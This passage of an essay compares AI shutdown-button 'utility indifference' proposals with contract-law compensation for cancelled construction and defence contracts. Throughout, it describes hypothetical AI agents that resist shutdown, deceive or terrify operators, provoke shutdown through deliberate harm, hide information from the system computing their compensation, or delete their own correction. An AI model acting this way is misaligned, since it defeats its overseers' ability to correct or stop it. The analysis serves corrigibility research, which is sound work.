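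Other ways of compensating a contractor use the same subtraction but restore a different position. Reliance damages restore the position the contractor would have been in without the contract, according to the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law reproduced in Open Casebook's *Breach*. A federal settlement restores a position between that one and full performance. The losing contract in the table is the earlier example, in which the builder has spent 50 and would lose 25 by finishing.

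| Payment | Position it restores | Profitable contract | Losing contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expectation damages | Finishing the job | 60 | 25 |
| Federal settlement | Profit or loss on the finished part | 50 | 40 |
| Reliance damages | Never having signed | 40 | 50 |

Only the first of these equals the correction term. On the profitable contract, the federal settlement falls 10 short.

The correction can also be negative. If the builder had spent only 10 on the losing contract, it would have to spend another 115 to finish and earn the price of 100. It would therefore be indifferent between finishing and paying the buyer 15 to be released. The federal formula would instead pay the builder 8. An agent's correction term is negative whenever the agent expects to score more on the shutdown objective than on the normal one.

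In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Behan* (1884), nobody could establish the value of finishing the work. Behan had taken over a contract to cover part of the Mississippi riverbed at New Orleans with cane mats. The government stopped the work after a board of engineers concluded the plan would not succeed. Behan had spent about $33,193, after deducting what he recovered by selling his equipment and materials. He said he could have finished for another $10,000 and been paid $52,000, for a profit of about $8,807. He therefore claimed $42,000, which equals his spending plus his expected profit, or the price minus the cost he avoided.

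The Supreme Court agreed that a contractor in his position could recover both spending and profit, but it upheld an award of his spending alone because the evidence did not show whether he would have made a profit or a loss. In utility indifference terms, the award set the unproved bonus to zero.

Utility indifference does not require this kind of proof, because the calculation uses the agent's own forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke specify that the correction must be based on the agent's model of the world even if that model is wrong. This makes sense if the aim is to influence the agent's choices. If the builder wrongly believed that it would have made a profit of 30, it would need 70 to be indifferent to the cancellation. A court would consider 60 full compensation, but the builder would consider itself 10 short and still have a reason to fight the cancellation. A court could not safely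 pay contractors whatever they claimed to expect, since they would exaggerate. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that the designers can build the agent's actual expectations into its utility function.

The version by Soares and colleagues also differs from expectation damages in that it bases the bonus on the cases where the operators don't press the button, which may be unlike the cases where they do. Suppose the builder can't tell at the start whether its job will be the profitable one or the losing one, and the buyer cancels only if it is the losing one. Every job that continues then earns 20. When the buyer cancels the losing job, on which the builder has spent 50, the bonus is 20 − (−50) = 70. Expectation damages would be only 25, because they depend on how that job would have turned out.

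Armstrong's random event on the wire avoids the mismatch. A later variant in *Indifference utility functions* does the same by comparing cases where the operators press the button and the change goes through with cases where it happens to fail after they press it. Here, that would mean comparing the cancelled losing job with an identical one whose cancellation notice got lost in the post. The second job would end with a loss of 25, so the correction would be −25 − (−50) = 25, the same as expectation damages.

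## What happens when the compensation is too low or too high?

An AI agent has a reason to prevent its shutdown if it scores too little for shutting down, and a reason to cause it if it scores too much. A contractor has similar incentives when its settlement differs from what it would make by finishing the job.

### Two theorems about the wrong amount

Soares and colleagues prove this for a simple agent that has no correction term. If the operators press the button, the agent gets a fixed score for shutting down and a lower one for carrying on. If they don't, its score depends on how well it achieves its normal objective. Any shutdown score above the score for carrying on will make the agent stop once someone has pressed the button, but the exact number also affects what the agent does beforehand.

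Theorem 1 covers actions that set back the normal objective but make the operators less likely to press the button, such as deceiving them. If the shutdown score is below a certain threshold, the agent prefers such an action to its default behaviour. Theorem 2 shows that if the score is above a certain threshold, the agent will accept a setback to the normal objective to make the operators more likely to press the button.

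If the compensation is too high, the agent has a reason to seek shutdown. An agent that cannot reach the button itself has to get its operators to press it, and they press it when the agent does something bad. Soares and colleagues warn that the agent might therefore do harm deliberately.

Some actions that fit the theorems are not manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra care to ensure that a sub-agent obeys shutdown commands, and this might reassure the operators enough that they don't press the shutdown button.

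### How much error is tolerable

Suppose that influencing the decision costs x and changes the probability of cancellation by d. If the value of finishing and the value of being cancelled differ by g, the expected gain from influencing the decision is d × g. This is worthwhile only if d × g is more than x, which means that g must be more than x/d.

For example, a builder will make 20 by finishing a job (in units of $10,000, as before). A lobbying campaign costs 1 and can move the probability of cancellation by 0.2 in either direction, so x/d is 5. The builder has no reason to lobby if cancellation would leave it with between 15 and 25. If cancellation would leave it with 14, a campaign to save the contract would gain the builder 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 on average, more than the campaign costs. If the campaign cost only 0.1, the safe range would shrink to between 19.5 and 20.5.

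The two theorems give a slightly different range because they count the loss from interfering only when the agent keeps running. If it shuts down, its score is fixed, so a setback to the normal objective doesn't affect it. The gap therefore has to exceed q × x/d, where q is the probability that the agent keeps running after it has interfered. If that probability is 60% without interference, and interference raises it to 80% or lowers it to 40%, the thresholds are 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 16 and 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 22.

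| Cost of influence | Safe range if the cost always applies | Safe range if it applies only when work continues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 to 25 | 16 to 22 |
| 0.1 | 19.5 to 20.5 | 19.6 to 20.2 |

The agent's range is narrower above 20 than below it, because an agent that sabotages its project to provoke shutdown is less likely to be running afterwards and so less likely to be affected by the damage. If it can make shutdown certain, q is zero and the damage doesn't affect it at all. Any shutdown score above 20 would then be enough to make it sabotage the project, however severe the damage. A contractor that provoked a cancellation would still have to pay for the campaign and find new customers afterwards.

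Each threshold also applies to only one action. If an agent has several ways to influence its operators, the one with the lowest x/d determines the safe range, and the designers may not know what it is. Rough indifference is therefore good enough only if x/d is high for every way the agent could influence the decision.

### Applying the range to the two building contracts

Both builders from the earlier examples are outside their safe ranges, even if a campaign costs 1 and changes the probability by only 0.2.

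The builder with the profitable contract makes 10 if the government cancels and 20 if the builder finishes the work. A campaign to save the contract costs the builder 1 and gains it 2 on average. To remove the incentive to campaign, the government would have to pay the builder between 55 and 65, but the settlement is 50.

The builder with the losing contract loses 25 if it finishes the work and 10 if the government cancels, so it gains 3 on average from campaigning for cancellation. The safe payment would be between 20 and 30, but the settlement is 40, even after the loss adjustment.

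Both incentives weaken as the work progresses and the gap narrows. The profitable builder no longer has a reason to lobby once it has spent 60 of its expected 80, and the losing builder once it has spent 100 of its expected 125. If a campaign cost only 0.1, they would have a reason to lobby until they had spent 78 and 122.5 respectively. The incentive to interfere is therefore strongest early, which is also when cancelling saves the buyer the most money.

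### Why a fixed payment drifts out of range

A payment that is right when the parties agree on it can be wrong by the time it is due. Suppose the buyer and the profitable builder agree at the start that the buyer will pay 60 if it cancels halfway through. If the work goes to plan, the builder will have spent 40 by then and will make a profit of 20 whether it stops or finishes.

Suppose the price of steel rises, and the second half of the job will cost 55 instead of 40. Finishing would bring in a profit of only 5, but cancellation would still leave the builder with 20. The builder would be 15 better off if the buyer cancelled, which is well outside the tolerance of 5. If steel gets cheaper and the second half will cost 30, finishing is worth 30, so cancellation would leave the builder 10 worse off. A schedule with a different payment for each stage of the work would allow for normal progress,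 but not for unexpected price changes.

A fixed shutdown score can also become too low or too high as an AI agent's prospects change. An agent that has had a windfall will resist shutdown, as in the lottery example, while Soares and colleagues point out that an agent may cause its own shutdown to escape the loss after a setback. The easier it is for the agent to influence whether it is shut down, the smaller the change that will push it out of range. With a cost of 0.1 and a shift of 0.2, the builder's range is only 0.5 on either side, so a 2% rise in the cost of the remaining work would be enough to push the builder outside it. Utility indifference therefore recalculates the correction as the agent's prospects change, though that has other problems.

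### Agreed damages and the rule against penalties

Contract law has long dealt with payments that are too high. Parties often agree in advance what one will owe the other for a breach. Lawyers call the sum "liquidated damages" if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss and a "penalty" if its purpose is to frighten the other side into performing. Courts in English-speaking countries have traditionally enforced liquidated damages but not penalties. This rule doesn't govern federal settlements, because a termination for convenience is not a breach, but the incentives are similar.

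Goetz and Scott (1977), in *Liquidated Damages, Penalties and the Just Compensation Principle*, trace the rule back more than five centuries, to when people secured promises with sealed bonds that could let them recover twice. Judges had few ways to deal with fraud and grew suspicious of the sums in these bonds. According to the International Franchise Association (2026), American courts later accepted agreed sums as an alternative to an unpredictable jury award when the real loss was hard to establish, but still refused to enforce unreasonable sums.

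Courts disagree about what to do when an agreed sum no longer matches the loss. *An Austrian Perspective on the Law of Liquidated Damages* (Wang, 2012) describes three approaches in US states. Some courts consider only whether the sum was a reasonable forecast when the parties signed. Others take a "second look" at the time of the breach and enforce the sum if it is reasonable compared with either the forecast or the actual loss. A stricter group requires it to be reasonable compared with both. Only this last approach would reject a sum that was reasonable at signing but has since become far too high.

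It is also unclear how close the sum has to be to the loss. In 1991, the Kansas Court of Appeals considered a sum that exceeded the seller's expected loss by 16.5% or 41%, depending on how one calculated the expected profit. The court thought the sum looked unreasonable, but said the clause could still stand if the sum was reasonable compared with the actual loss.

An Australian court went further in *Citicorp v Hendry*, a case about a four-year lease of three cranes. According to *The Rule Against Penalties in Contract* (1990), an article in the Melbourne University Law Review, the court struck down a carefully drafted clause because the finance company might have made a windfall if the lease ended early. Australia's High Court later took a less strict view, saying that courts should reject a sum only if it is extravagant or unconscionable.

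Courts object much less to agreed sums that are too low than to sums that are too high. Wang finds that they rarely strike down low sums, and cites a New Jersey case in which the court enforced an agreed sum although the real loss was significantly higher. Applying the same leniency to an AI agent would leave half of the problem unsolved, because a payment that is too low gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown.

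### The temptation to cause a breach

*Liquidated Damages v. Penalties* (Clarkson, Miller and Muris, 1978) gave an economic reason for refusing to enforce excessive sums. As Wang summarises the argument, a party that would receive more from a breach than from performance has an incentive to induce the other side to breach. The other side then has to spend money to detect and prevent this. Both efforts waste resources because they produce nothing of value.

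Suppose a builder owes its customer 1 for each day that a building is late, but a day's delay costs the customer only 0.2. The customer gains 0.8 for every day of delay, and could cause delays by taking longer to approve the drawings. The 1990 Melbourne article gives similar examples, such as withholding information at a critical moment or failing to cut through red tape. It adds that a wary supplier might have to research how often a customer has been the "victim" of a breach before.

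Clarkson and colleagues thought that only some excessive sums were dangerous. A court will refuse to enforce the clause if it discovers that the protected party induced the breach, so inducing one is profitable only if it is hard to detect. It is most likely to be hard to detect when one side needs the other's cooperation to do its job. They therefore wanted courts to require a reasonable sum in cases like daily payments for construction delays, but to enforce any sum where the protected party has no opportunity or incentive to cause a breach covertly, as with a promise not to compete.

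Clarkson and colleagues were writing about contracts, but these conditions are also a useful test for an AI agent. Operators who rely on an agent's own reports to decide whether to shut it down need its cooperation and may find interference hard to detect. The simple agent in Theorem 2 also gets its shutdown score whatever the reason for the shutdown. The designers could try to withhold the score when the agent provoked the shutdown, as a court would, but only if they could tell that it had done so.

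### The case for enforcing high payments

Some scholars would let parties agree on almost any sum. Goetz and Scott treated a high payment as a form of insurance for a customer who values a job more than the market does but may be unable to prove this in court. The supplier is best placed to provide this insurance because it knows how likely it is to fail and can reduce that risk. Wang also notes the argument that the customer has probably paid a higher price in return for the clause, so if a court strikes it down, the supplier keeps the extra money without bearing the risk.

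The 1990 Melbourne article accepts that a high payment can tempt people to cause a breach. It argues that courts should still enforce sums freely negotiated by parties of similar bargaining power, and refuse only if there was duress or unconscionable conduct, or if one party falsely alleged or induced the breach. This seems sensible where the court can find out what happened, but it does little about the hard-to-detect inducement that worries Clarkson and colleagues.

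In *A theory of efficient penalty* (2001), the legal scholar Larry DiMatteo argues that courts should stop rejecting penalties outright, because some are efficient. Wang explains that an efficient penalty is low enough to allow a worthwhile breach but high enough to make the party that breaks the contract share its gain. Suppose that cancelling a job saves the buyer 10 more than it costs the builder. A payment that leaves the builder with 24, instead of the 20 it would have made by finishing, gives it 4 of that gain. If a campaign to provoke the cancellation costs 1 and raises its probability by 0.2, the builder has no reason to run it, because the expected gain is only 0.8. If the campaign costs 0.1, the builder does have a reason. Sharing the gain is therefore safe only when influencing the cancellation costs the builder more than it can expect to gain.

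Edlin and Schwartz, in *Optimal Penalties in Contracts*, express the payment as a multiple of the injured party's expectation damages. The traditional rule prohibits multiples above 1. By this measure, the federal settlement pays the profitable builder about 0.83 times its expectation damages and the losing builder 1.6 times. Edlin and Schwartz argue that any multiple can be efficient or inefficient, depending on its purpose. A high multiple may encourage useful investment, but a dominant seller can also use it to keep out competitors, who would have to cut their prices enough to cover the customer's cancellation payment. They want courts to judge the clause by its purpose instead of its size.

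The law has moved in this direction in some places. *An Examination of Judicial Reasoning* (DiMatteo, 2018) describes how the UK Supreme Court found a commercial justification for two clauses that would have failed the traditional test, and so upheld them. Civil-law countries generally enforce penalties unless they are manifestly excessive, an approach that *Behavioural Case for Contractual Penalties under the Common Law* considers superior. These scholars and judges can accept that overpayment creates a temptation, because they think the benefits of a high payment can outweigh it. The shutdown problem, however, requires an agent with no incentive at all to provoke its shutdown.

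### Contractors that wanted a termination for convenience

A contractor that is losing money can ask the government to release it from the contract. When its costs of performing a contract changed, a company called Capy requested a no-cost cancellation. The agency instead terminated the contract for default, blaming the contractor. According to SmallGovCon, a blog on government contracting, the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals ruled that asking to be released was not a clear refusal to perform, and converted the default into a termination for convenience. The blog says that such requests are not unusual.

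Provoking a cancellation through bad work is riskier. Suppose that, at a cost of 1, the losing builder could raise the chance of a termination for convenience by 0.2, but would also raise the chance of a default by 0.1. The termination would leave it 15 better off than finishing, an average gain of 3. If a default left the builder unpaid for the 50 it had spent, it would be 25 worse off than if it had finished, an average loss of 2.5. After the cost of 1, it would lose 0.5 on average by trying. The threat of default therefore offsets much of the temptation created by the settlement, but a contractor that did succeed would have good reason to hide what it had done.

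The best-documented dispute over the two kinds of termination concerns the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics agreed in 1988 to develop for the US Navy at a fixed price. The Justice Department's *Appeals Court Affirms Government’s Default Termination of Navy Contract* says the programme ran into serious technical difficulties, and that the Navy terminated the contract in 1991 after the Defense Department refused to approve more money. The Los Angeles Times' *2 Defense Firms Plan $3-Billion Suit Over Pact* (1991) reported that the companies faced a significant loss and would argue that the Navy had known the work would cost more than the contract price.

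The Navy had terminated the A-12 contract for default, and the companies sued to convert this into a termination for convenience. GAO's *Information on the A-12 Default Termination* explains that the government would then owe most of their costs. A trial court ordered the conversion in 1995. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the court allowed the companies no profit but did not deduct their expected loss. FlightGlobal reports that the final award was $1.2 billion plus interest.

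An appeals court overturned the award in 1999. If the default termination stood, the companies would have to repay more than $1 billion in progress payments, according to Route Fifty's *Federal Contract Law* (2003). The difference between winning and losing was therefore at least $2.2 billion before interest, and each percentage point that litigation added to the companies' chance of winning was worth about $22 million. By 2003, the case had produced 12 judicial opinions and every attempt at mediation had failed. An appeals court later upheld the default termination, and the two sides settled after 23 years. The Justice Department's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running “A-12” Litigation* values the aircraft and services that the Navy received at $400 million.

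The A-12 case shows how hard contractors will fight over a large difference in compensation, but it doesn't show that they provoked the cancellation. The government told the court that the companies had sought "extraordinary" relief from the contract's terms because they faced default, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Court Overturns Award in Navy Contract Case*. That suggests they wanted better terms more than they wanted the contract cancelled. They may also have had a legitimate grievance. Fox, in *A-12 Termination Sets Harmful Precedent*, blames the Defense Department for using a fixed price for a research project and managing it badly, and argues that the department should have terminated the contract for convenience and paid the cost.

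## Can exact compensation still be exploited?

A party that receives exact compensation can still exploit it by influencing which cases end in cancellation or how its loss is measured. The 2015 version of utility indifference is vulnerable to the first kind of manipulation. There is a plausible fix, but it works only if the calculation reflects the agent's true position when the shutdown order arrives.

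### Choosing which cases end in shutdown

Soares and colleagues base the compensation on the average outcome when nobody presses the button, so the agent can raise the compensation by arranging to be shut down in cases that would otherwise turn out badly.

In their example, the agent's normal objective scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can watch the toss, or it can build an arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. If it watches, heads and tails are equally common among the cases without a press, so the average score in those cases is 5. If it builds the arm, the button goes unpressed only on heads, so the average is 10. The correction term then makes shutdown worth 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 whichever way the coin falls, although the coin still lands tails half the time.

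Such an agent may gamble even when it is very unlikely to win. Suppose it can choose between a guaranteed utility of 9 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10, with nothing otherwise. If it also arranges to be shut down whenever the gamble fails, it values the gamble at 10 and gives up the guaranteed 9.

The incentive also works in reverse. If someone else has installed an arm that presses the button on heads, the average is 0, and the agent gains by removing the arm. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent might try to change its operators if they tended to shut it down after what it considered very good news. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to doing something destructive after every disappointment so that its operators would shut it down.

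They compare this to "managing the news", a criticism the philosopher David Lewis made of evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be a sign of, not only by what it causes. The agent acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so a commitment to press it on tails looks to the agent like a way of preventing tails.

A badly written contract could create the same incentive. Suppose a builder takes on ten jobs for one buyer. Five will earn a profit of 10 each (in units of $10,000, as before) and five will break even. The buyer promises that any cancelled job will leave the builder with the average profit on the jobs it completes. If the buyer cancels jobs at random, that average will be about 5, which is fair overall. But if the builder can get the five break-even jobs cancelled, the average rises to 10, and the buyer owes that profit on the cancelled jobs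 too. The builder then does half the work and earns a total profit of 100 instead of 50.

### Measuring the loss from the actual position

The fix is to compensate the agent for what it would have achieved from its actual position at the moment of shutdown. Once the coin has landed tails, continuing is worth 0, so shutdown should be worth 0 too.

| | Watch the coin | Build the arm |
|---|---|---|
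| Score if the coin lands heads | 10 | 10 |
| Score on tails, compensation based on the average | 0 | 10 |
| Expected utility | 5 | 10 |
| Score on tails, compensation based on the position | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility | 5 | 5 |

The agent no longer gains anything from the arm, so it wouldn't build it if doing so took any effort. The builder with ten jobs would get no profit for a cancelled break-even job, so its total would stay at 50.

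Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward works this way. They calculate it just after the change of objective, using everything the agent has done and observed, including how the coin landed, if it already has. Their theorem covers a change at a set time, but the reasoning extends to a button that someone might press at any moment. If, in every possible history, the agent expects the same total with or without the change, it can't gain by choosing in which histories the change occurs.

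A reader's comment on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* illustrates the idea with two people walking around London. Bob is heading for Tower Bridge and will earn £1 for each minute he arrives before midnight. Alice has a transmitter with a button that changes his destination to St Paul's Cathedral. When someone presses it, a device notes where Bob is, estimates both journey times and adjusts his pay so his expected reward stays the same. If he is 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, the device adds £10.

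The device also takes account of current traffic. Suppose it is 10 p.m. and a road closure has just put the bridge 50 minutes away instead of 20. Bob would now earn £70 by carrying on. The cathedral, still 30 minutes away, would earn him £90, so the device would deduct £20 if Alice pressed the button. Bob would get £70 either way, so he has no reason to snatch the transmitter. If the device still added £10, as it would have before the road closed, he could get £100 by pressing the button himself.

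### Whether critics accept the repair

The commenter believes this fully solves the narrow problem of switching an agent between two objectives without giving it a reason to control the switch, and wonders why people still call the problem open. The post reprints material from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where most of the 2015 paper's team worked. In that material, MIRI considers several simple fixes, then dismisses the next "clever idea" as equivalent to making the agent believe that nobody can press the button. MIRI argues that after every setback, such an agent would terrify its user to get the button pressed.

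That objection is right about the 2015 design, but only half of it applies to Bob. He does plan his route as if Alice will never press the button. But he gains nothing by frightening her into pressing it after a setback, because the device compensates him only for the prospects he has left. Soares and colleagues also thought this second flaw might be fixable by asking what would have happened without the press, instead of averaging over the cases where no press occurred. They left the details to later work.

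*Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* examines one way of doing this and finds it unsatisfactory. In this design, a hidden mechanism very rarely, and at random, stops the button from going down, and another pushes it down equally rarely. Otherwise, the button works normally. The agent's utility function counts only the rare cases where one of the mechanisms acts. Physical force on the button makes no difference in those cases, so the agent has no reason to press the button or guard it, and the arm in the coin example would be useless too.

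The first problem is that the agent will accept bad bets. In the cases it cares about, the button's movement is unrelated to what the operators want. The agent might therefore bet that the button will stay up even while an operator is reaching for it. Soares and colleagues had noticed a similar weakness in Armstrong's original version.

The second problem is that if people try to shut the agent down and the button fails, they may resort to other means, such as bombs. The agent cares about exactly these cases, so it has a reason to make sure in advance that nobody will resist, perhaps by manipulating people. Telling the operators not to fight back would be a fragile solution.

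Something similar could happen with a builder whose compensation depends on what it would have earned if the cancellation notice had been lost in the post. The buyer would still want to cancel, so it might withhold approvals or dispute every invoice. If finishing the job would earn the builder 20 with a cooperative buyer but only 12 with a hostile one, the compensation would be based on 12. The builder would therefore have a reason to limit the buyer's ability to make trouble, which could raise its compensation by up to 8.

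Bob's device could avoid this by valuing his journey as if Alice had never wanted to redirect him. Someone would then have to specify how that evening would have gone. This is easy for a walk across London, but much harder for an agent whose work depends on how people respond to it. This change solves the coin example and probably the narrow problem, provided "carrying on" has a clear meaning.

### Private information

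The repair also works only if the calculation includes everything the agent knows. Suppose the agent sees how the coin lands before the result reaches the system that calculates its compensation. The system still treats heads and tails as equally likely, so it values carrying on at 5. If the agent sees tails, it can press the button and get 5 instead of 0. If it sees heads, it carries on and gets 10. On average it gets 7.5, halfway between the honest result and the result with the arm.

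A contractor can profit from private information in the same way. A builder that discovers bad ground under the site would like the buyer to cancel before anyone else finds out, while the forecast for the remaining work still looks good. After a cancellation, the contractor still usually knows more than the buyer about what it has spent and what it would have earned, so buyers check its figures.

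### How the government checks a claim

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Additional Principles for Fixed-Price Contracts Terminated for Convenience* requires a contractor to support its settlement proposal with adequate accounting data. The preferred method is to list materials, partly finished goods, tools, engineering and other costs separately. If the government cancels a whole construction contract, the builder instead claims its total costs, itemised. Contractors must also submit lists of leftover inventory, normally within 120 days. A contractor without actual cost figures can use estimates only if the contracting officer approves the method.

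A contractor may also claim average costs, which partly brings back the problem with the coin. Suppose a manufacturer spends an average of 10 on each machine, but the cancelled machines cost only 7 each because its workers had become faster. It would gain 3 per machine by claiming the average. The rules limit this by allowing averages only under accounting principles that the contractor follows consistently, so it can't switch to averages just to increase a particular settlement.

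The rules deliberately don't require complete accuracy. Officers must keep record-keeping to the minimum that will reasonably protect the public, and contractors aren't expected to run elaborate accounting systems just in case of a cancellation. The ceiling on the total payment, by contrast, requires no forecast.

Large claims normally get an audit. From July 2018, Defense Department officers had to request one for any proposal above $2 million, up from $750,000. Under the department's guidance, DFARS PGI's *General Principles*, the officer should list the contractor's figure for each item beside the amounts accepted, questioned, left unresolved and finally negotiated.

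Defense Contract Audit Agency auditors examined $57.2 billion in terminations and other contract claims in fiscal year 2024 and took exception to $2.29 billion, about 4% (*Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities*, 2025). The report doesn't give separate figures for terminations. Contracting officers also finished dealing with $814 million of exceptions in this category, some of which may date from earlier audits, and upheld $370 million, or 45%.

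When an officer allows a cost that an auditor questioned, the cost may be legitimate, because auditors can be wrong and the rules leave room for judgment. But if inflated costs fared no worse than other disputed costs, a contractor would keep more than half of the extra money even after an auditor had noticed it. Prosecution for a false claim would then be a more important deterrent than losing the money.

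These audits are also expensive for what they recover. The Defense Contract Audit Agency calculates that they saved about $2 for every dollar they cost, compared with nearly $12 for audits of proposed prices, which mostly take place before the government signs a contract. These savings may understate the benefit, since contractors who expect an audit may not claim doubtful costs. In separate audits of annual costs, contractors withdrew $4.2 billion from 1,229 submissions, either because they expected an audit or because they agreed with an auditor's objection.

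An audit also helps only if somebody acts on it. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Contracting Officer Actions on DoD Contracts Terminated for Convenience* (2023) reviewed 63 termination proposals worth about $1 billion, 38 of which had gone to auditors. In 17 of the 63, contracting officers had not adequately explained payments totaling $22.3 million. Auditors had questioned $7.9 million of this, and the other $14.4 million was in proposals that no auditor had examined.

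In one case, auditors questioned $37 million, and the officer failed to justify allowing $5.7 million of it. An Army officer paid an $8.4 million claim in full without requesting the required audit or legal review. Officials could not find the files for five other settlements, worth $2.7 million, and said most had been lost in a move to a new electronic filing system.

Missing explanations don't prove that the government overpaid, and the 63 cases were not a statistical sample. The $22.3 million is only about 2% of the total, though individual disputes can involve a much larger share. The DoD Inspector General (2018) investigated a complaint about a subcontractor that supplied titanium for the F-22 fighter. Auditors had questioned $825,910 of the subcontractor's $1,860,001 proposal, and the complaint alleged that the officer had approved the full amount despite their objections.

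### When the agent makes the estimate

In the theory of utility indifference, an AI agent doesn't submit a claim that it could inflate, because its compensation is calculated from its own forecasts, even if they are mistaken. Auditing those forecasts, as a buyer would audit a claim to avoid overpaying, would undo the agent's indifference. If an auditor replaced an optimistic forecast with a realistic one, the compensation would be less than the agent expected to lose from shutdown, which would give it a reason to resist.

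In a real system, however, a separate component might well calculate the correction, and its forecasts could differ from the agent's. The agent could then gain by showing it good news and hiding bad news before a shutdown, much as a contractor might do in its accounts before a cancellation. Operators would need to check whether the component had correctly measured the agent's expectations, which is harder than checking invoices.

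Carey studies a related danger, in which the agent's objective contains a mistake. The setting is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent doesn't know exactly what a human values and tries to learn it from the human's behaviour. In a simplified version, the agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the human's preferences. In one game out of ten, a programming error reverses a sign, and the agent values the −50 outcome at +54.

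The faulty agent takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it believes the action is worth at least 2. The human loses 50 in 5% of games, which lowers the average payoff over all games by 2.5. The other 95% of games add at most 1.9 to that average, so the human would do better not to play.

A shutdown command can prevent the harm in this game if the designers hard-code the agent to obey it. The human recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the agent starts on the risky one. A working agent then earns 1 and a faulty one does no harm, so the average payoff is 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the command works, it will do so.

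Carey adds the naive form of utility indifference described earlier. The human can again average 0.9 if the detour leaves the agent very slightly worse off, but no strategy gives the human a positive average if it leaves the agent very slightly better off. The human's safety so depends on a tiny difference unrelated to how much harm the agent could cause.

The compensation is still exact despite the sign error, because the payment is calculated from the agent's own mistaken values. But the payment covers only what happens after the agent reaches the button, and the agent decides whether to go there. Likewise, a builder who is fully compensated for any cancellation could accept a slightly better offer to move its work to a contract that the buyer has no right to cancel. The builder could do this without fearing cancellation, as long as it placed no value on the buyer's ability to cancel.

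### Deleting the correction

An agent that can modify itself might also remove the correction, since it would lose nothing by doing so. Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula suggests why. Suppose the old objective was worth 10 and the agent expects 4 from the new one. With the correction, its total is 4 + 10 − 4 = 10. If it tampers with its own programming and then expects only 1 from the new objective, its total is 1 + 10 − 1, which is still 10.

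Before the change, then, the agent has no reason to care how well it will pursue the new objective, or to preserve the machinery that will make it do so. It could delete that machinery to save even a trivial amount of computing time. By contrast, a contractor can't remove the buyer's right to cancel by crossing out the clause in its own copy of the contract.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest fixing this with a slightly smaller deduction. With a 99% deduction, the totals in the example become 10.04 and 10.01, so the agent has a small reason to leave its programming alone. But any stake in the new objective also gives it a reason to prepare for that objective too early, which the correction is meant to prevent.

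The concert robot gives out wristbands at the entrance and later sells drinks to the people wearing them. Giving everyone a wristband adds 1/600 per customer to its penalties at the entrance and about 0.495 to its earnings at the bar. It will therefore give everyone a wristband if the correction leaves out more than about 0.34% of its bar earnings. A 99% deduction would be too small to prevent this. A 99.9% deduction would be large enough, but would give the robot a stake of only a thousandth of its bar earnings in preserving the correction.

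## Does a fully compensated party still prepare for cancellation?

A fully compensated party has little financial reason to prepare for cancellation, because it does equally well whether or not the work goes ahead. It may waste its own investments and neglect precautions that would make cancellation easier for the other side. Economists have studied this problem in contracts since about 1980, and Soares and colleagues found that utility indifference has the same problem.

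### Investing as if completion were certain

The economist Steven Shavell first set out the theory of overreliance, which says that full compensation leads people to invest too much in contracts that might fall through. *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance* (Eisenberg and McDonnell, 2002) explains it with an example from Robert Cooter and Thomas Ulen's textbook. Yvonne owns a restaurant and hires a builder, Xavier, to finish new premises by September 1. She has to order extra food before then. A larger order will earn her more if he finishes on time but cost her more in storage if he is late.

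Let p be the probability that Xavier finishes on time and y the amount Yvonne spends on food. Her revenue is R₁(y) if he is on time and R₀(y) if he is late. The order that is best for the two of them together satisfies

p × R₁′(y) + (1 − p) × R₀′(y) = 1

where R₁′ and R₀′ are the extra revenue from one more dollar of food. In other words, Yvonne should keep adding to the order until the last dollar brings in one dollar on average.

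If Xavier is late, expectation damages require him to pay her the difference between R₁(y) and R₀(y). She then gets R₁(y) either way, so she keeps ordering until

R₁′(y) = 1

The probability of delay no longer affects her decision, so she orders too much food. Xavier bears the whole cost of a delay, so he has the right incentive to prevent one, given the size of her order. But he spends more on precautions than he would need to if she had ordered a sensible amount.

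The waste can be considerable. In a simpler hypothetical case, an investment of y earns 20√y if the buyer completes the contract and nothing if the buyer cancels. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the joint value is the average earnings minus the investment, or 10√y − y. Compensation doesn't directly change the joint value, because one party pays it to the other.

| If the buyer cancels, the investor receives | Investment chosen | Investor's expected gain | Joint expected value |
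|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| What it would have earned | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| A refund of its investment | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| A fixed payment of 100 | 25 | 75 | 25 |

Full compensation makes the investor spend four times as much as it should, which leaves no joint value. A refund does no better here, because the investor still loses nothing if the buyer cancels. If the buyer pays nothing, the investor spends the right amount, but the buyer can ignore the investor's loss when deciding whether to cancel.

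The fixed payment works because it doesn't grow with the investment. An investment of 25 earns 100 if the buyer completes the contract, so a payment of 100 also leaves the investor indifferent once it has invested. However, a fixed payment becomes too high or too low if prices or prospects change. Eisenberg and McDonnell, citing the legal scholar Richard Craswell, add that the investor will still choose the wrong amount if it misjudges the probability of a breach.

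### An agent that plans as if shutdown were impossible

Soares and colleagues prove a similar result for utility indifference in their Theorem 5. The agent chooses its first action exactly as if it had only the normal objective and believed that nobody would press the shutdown button. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this kind of behaviour "effective disbelief". The agent may know that shutdown is likely, but the correction term removes that probability from its calculation.

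If such an agent faced the investment above, it would maximise 20√y − y and spend 100, however likely shutdown was. With a 99% chance of shutdown, the best investment would be 0.01. Spending 100 would lose 98 on average, because the whole investment would be wasted 99 times out of 100. The agent's score wouldn't reflect this loss, but the materials, money or computing time would still be gone.

### Why contractors may overrely less than the theory predicts

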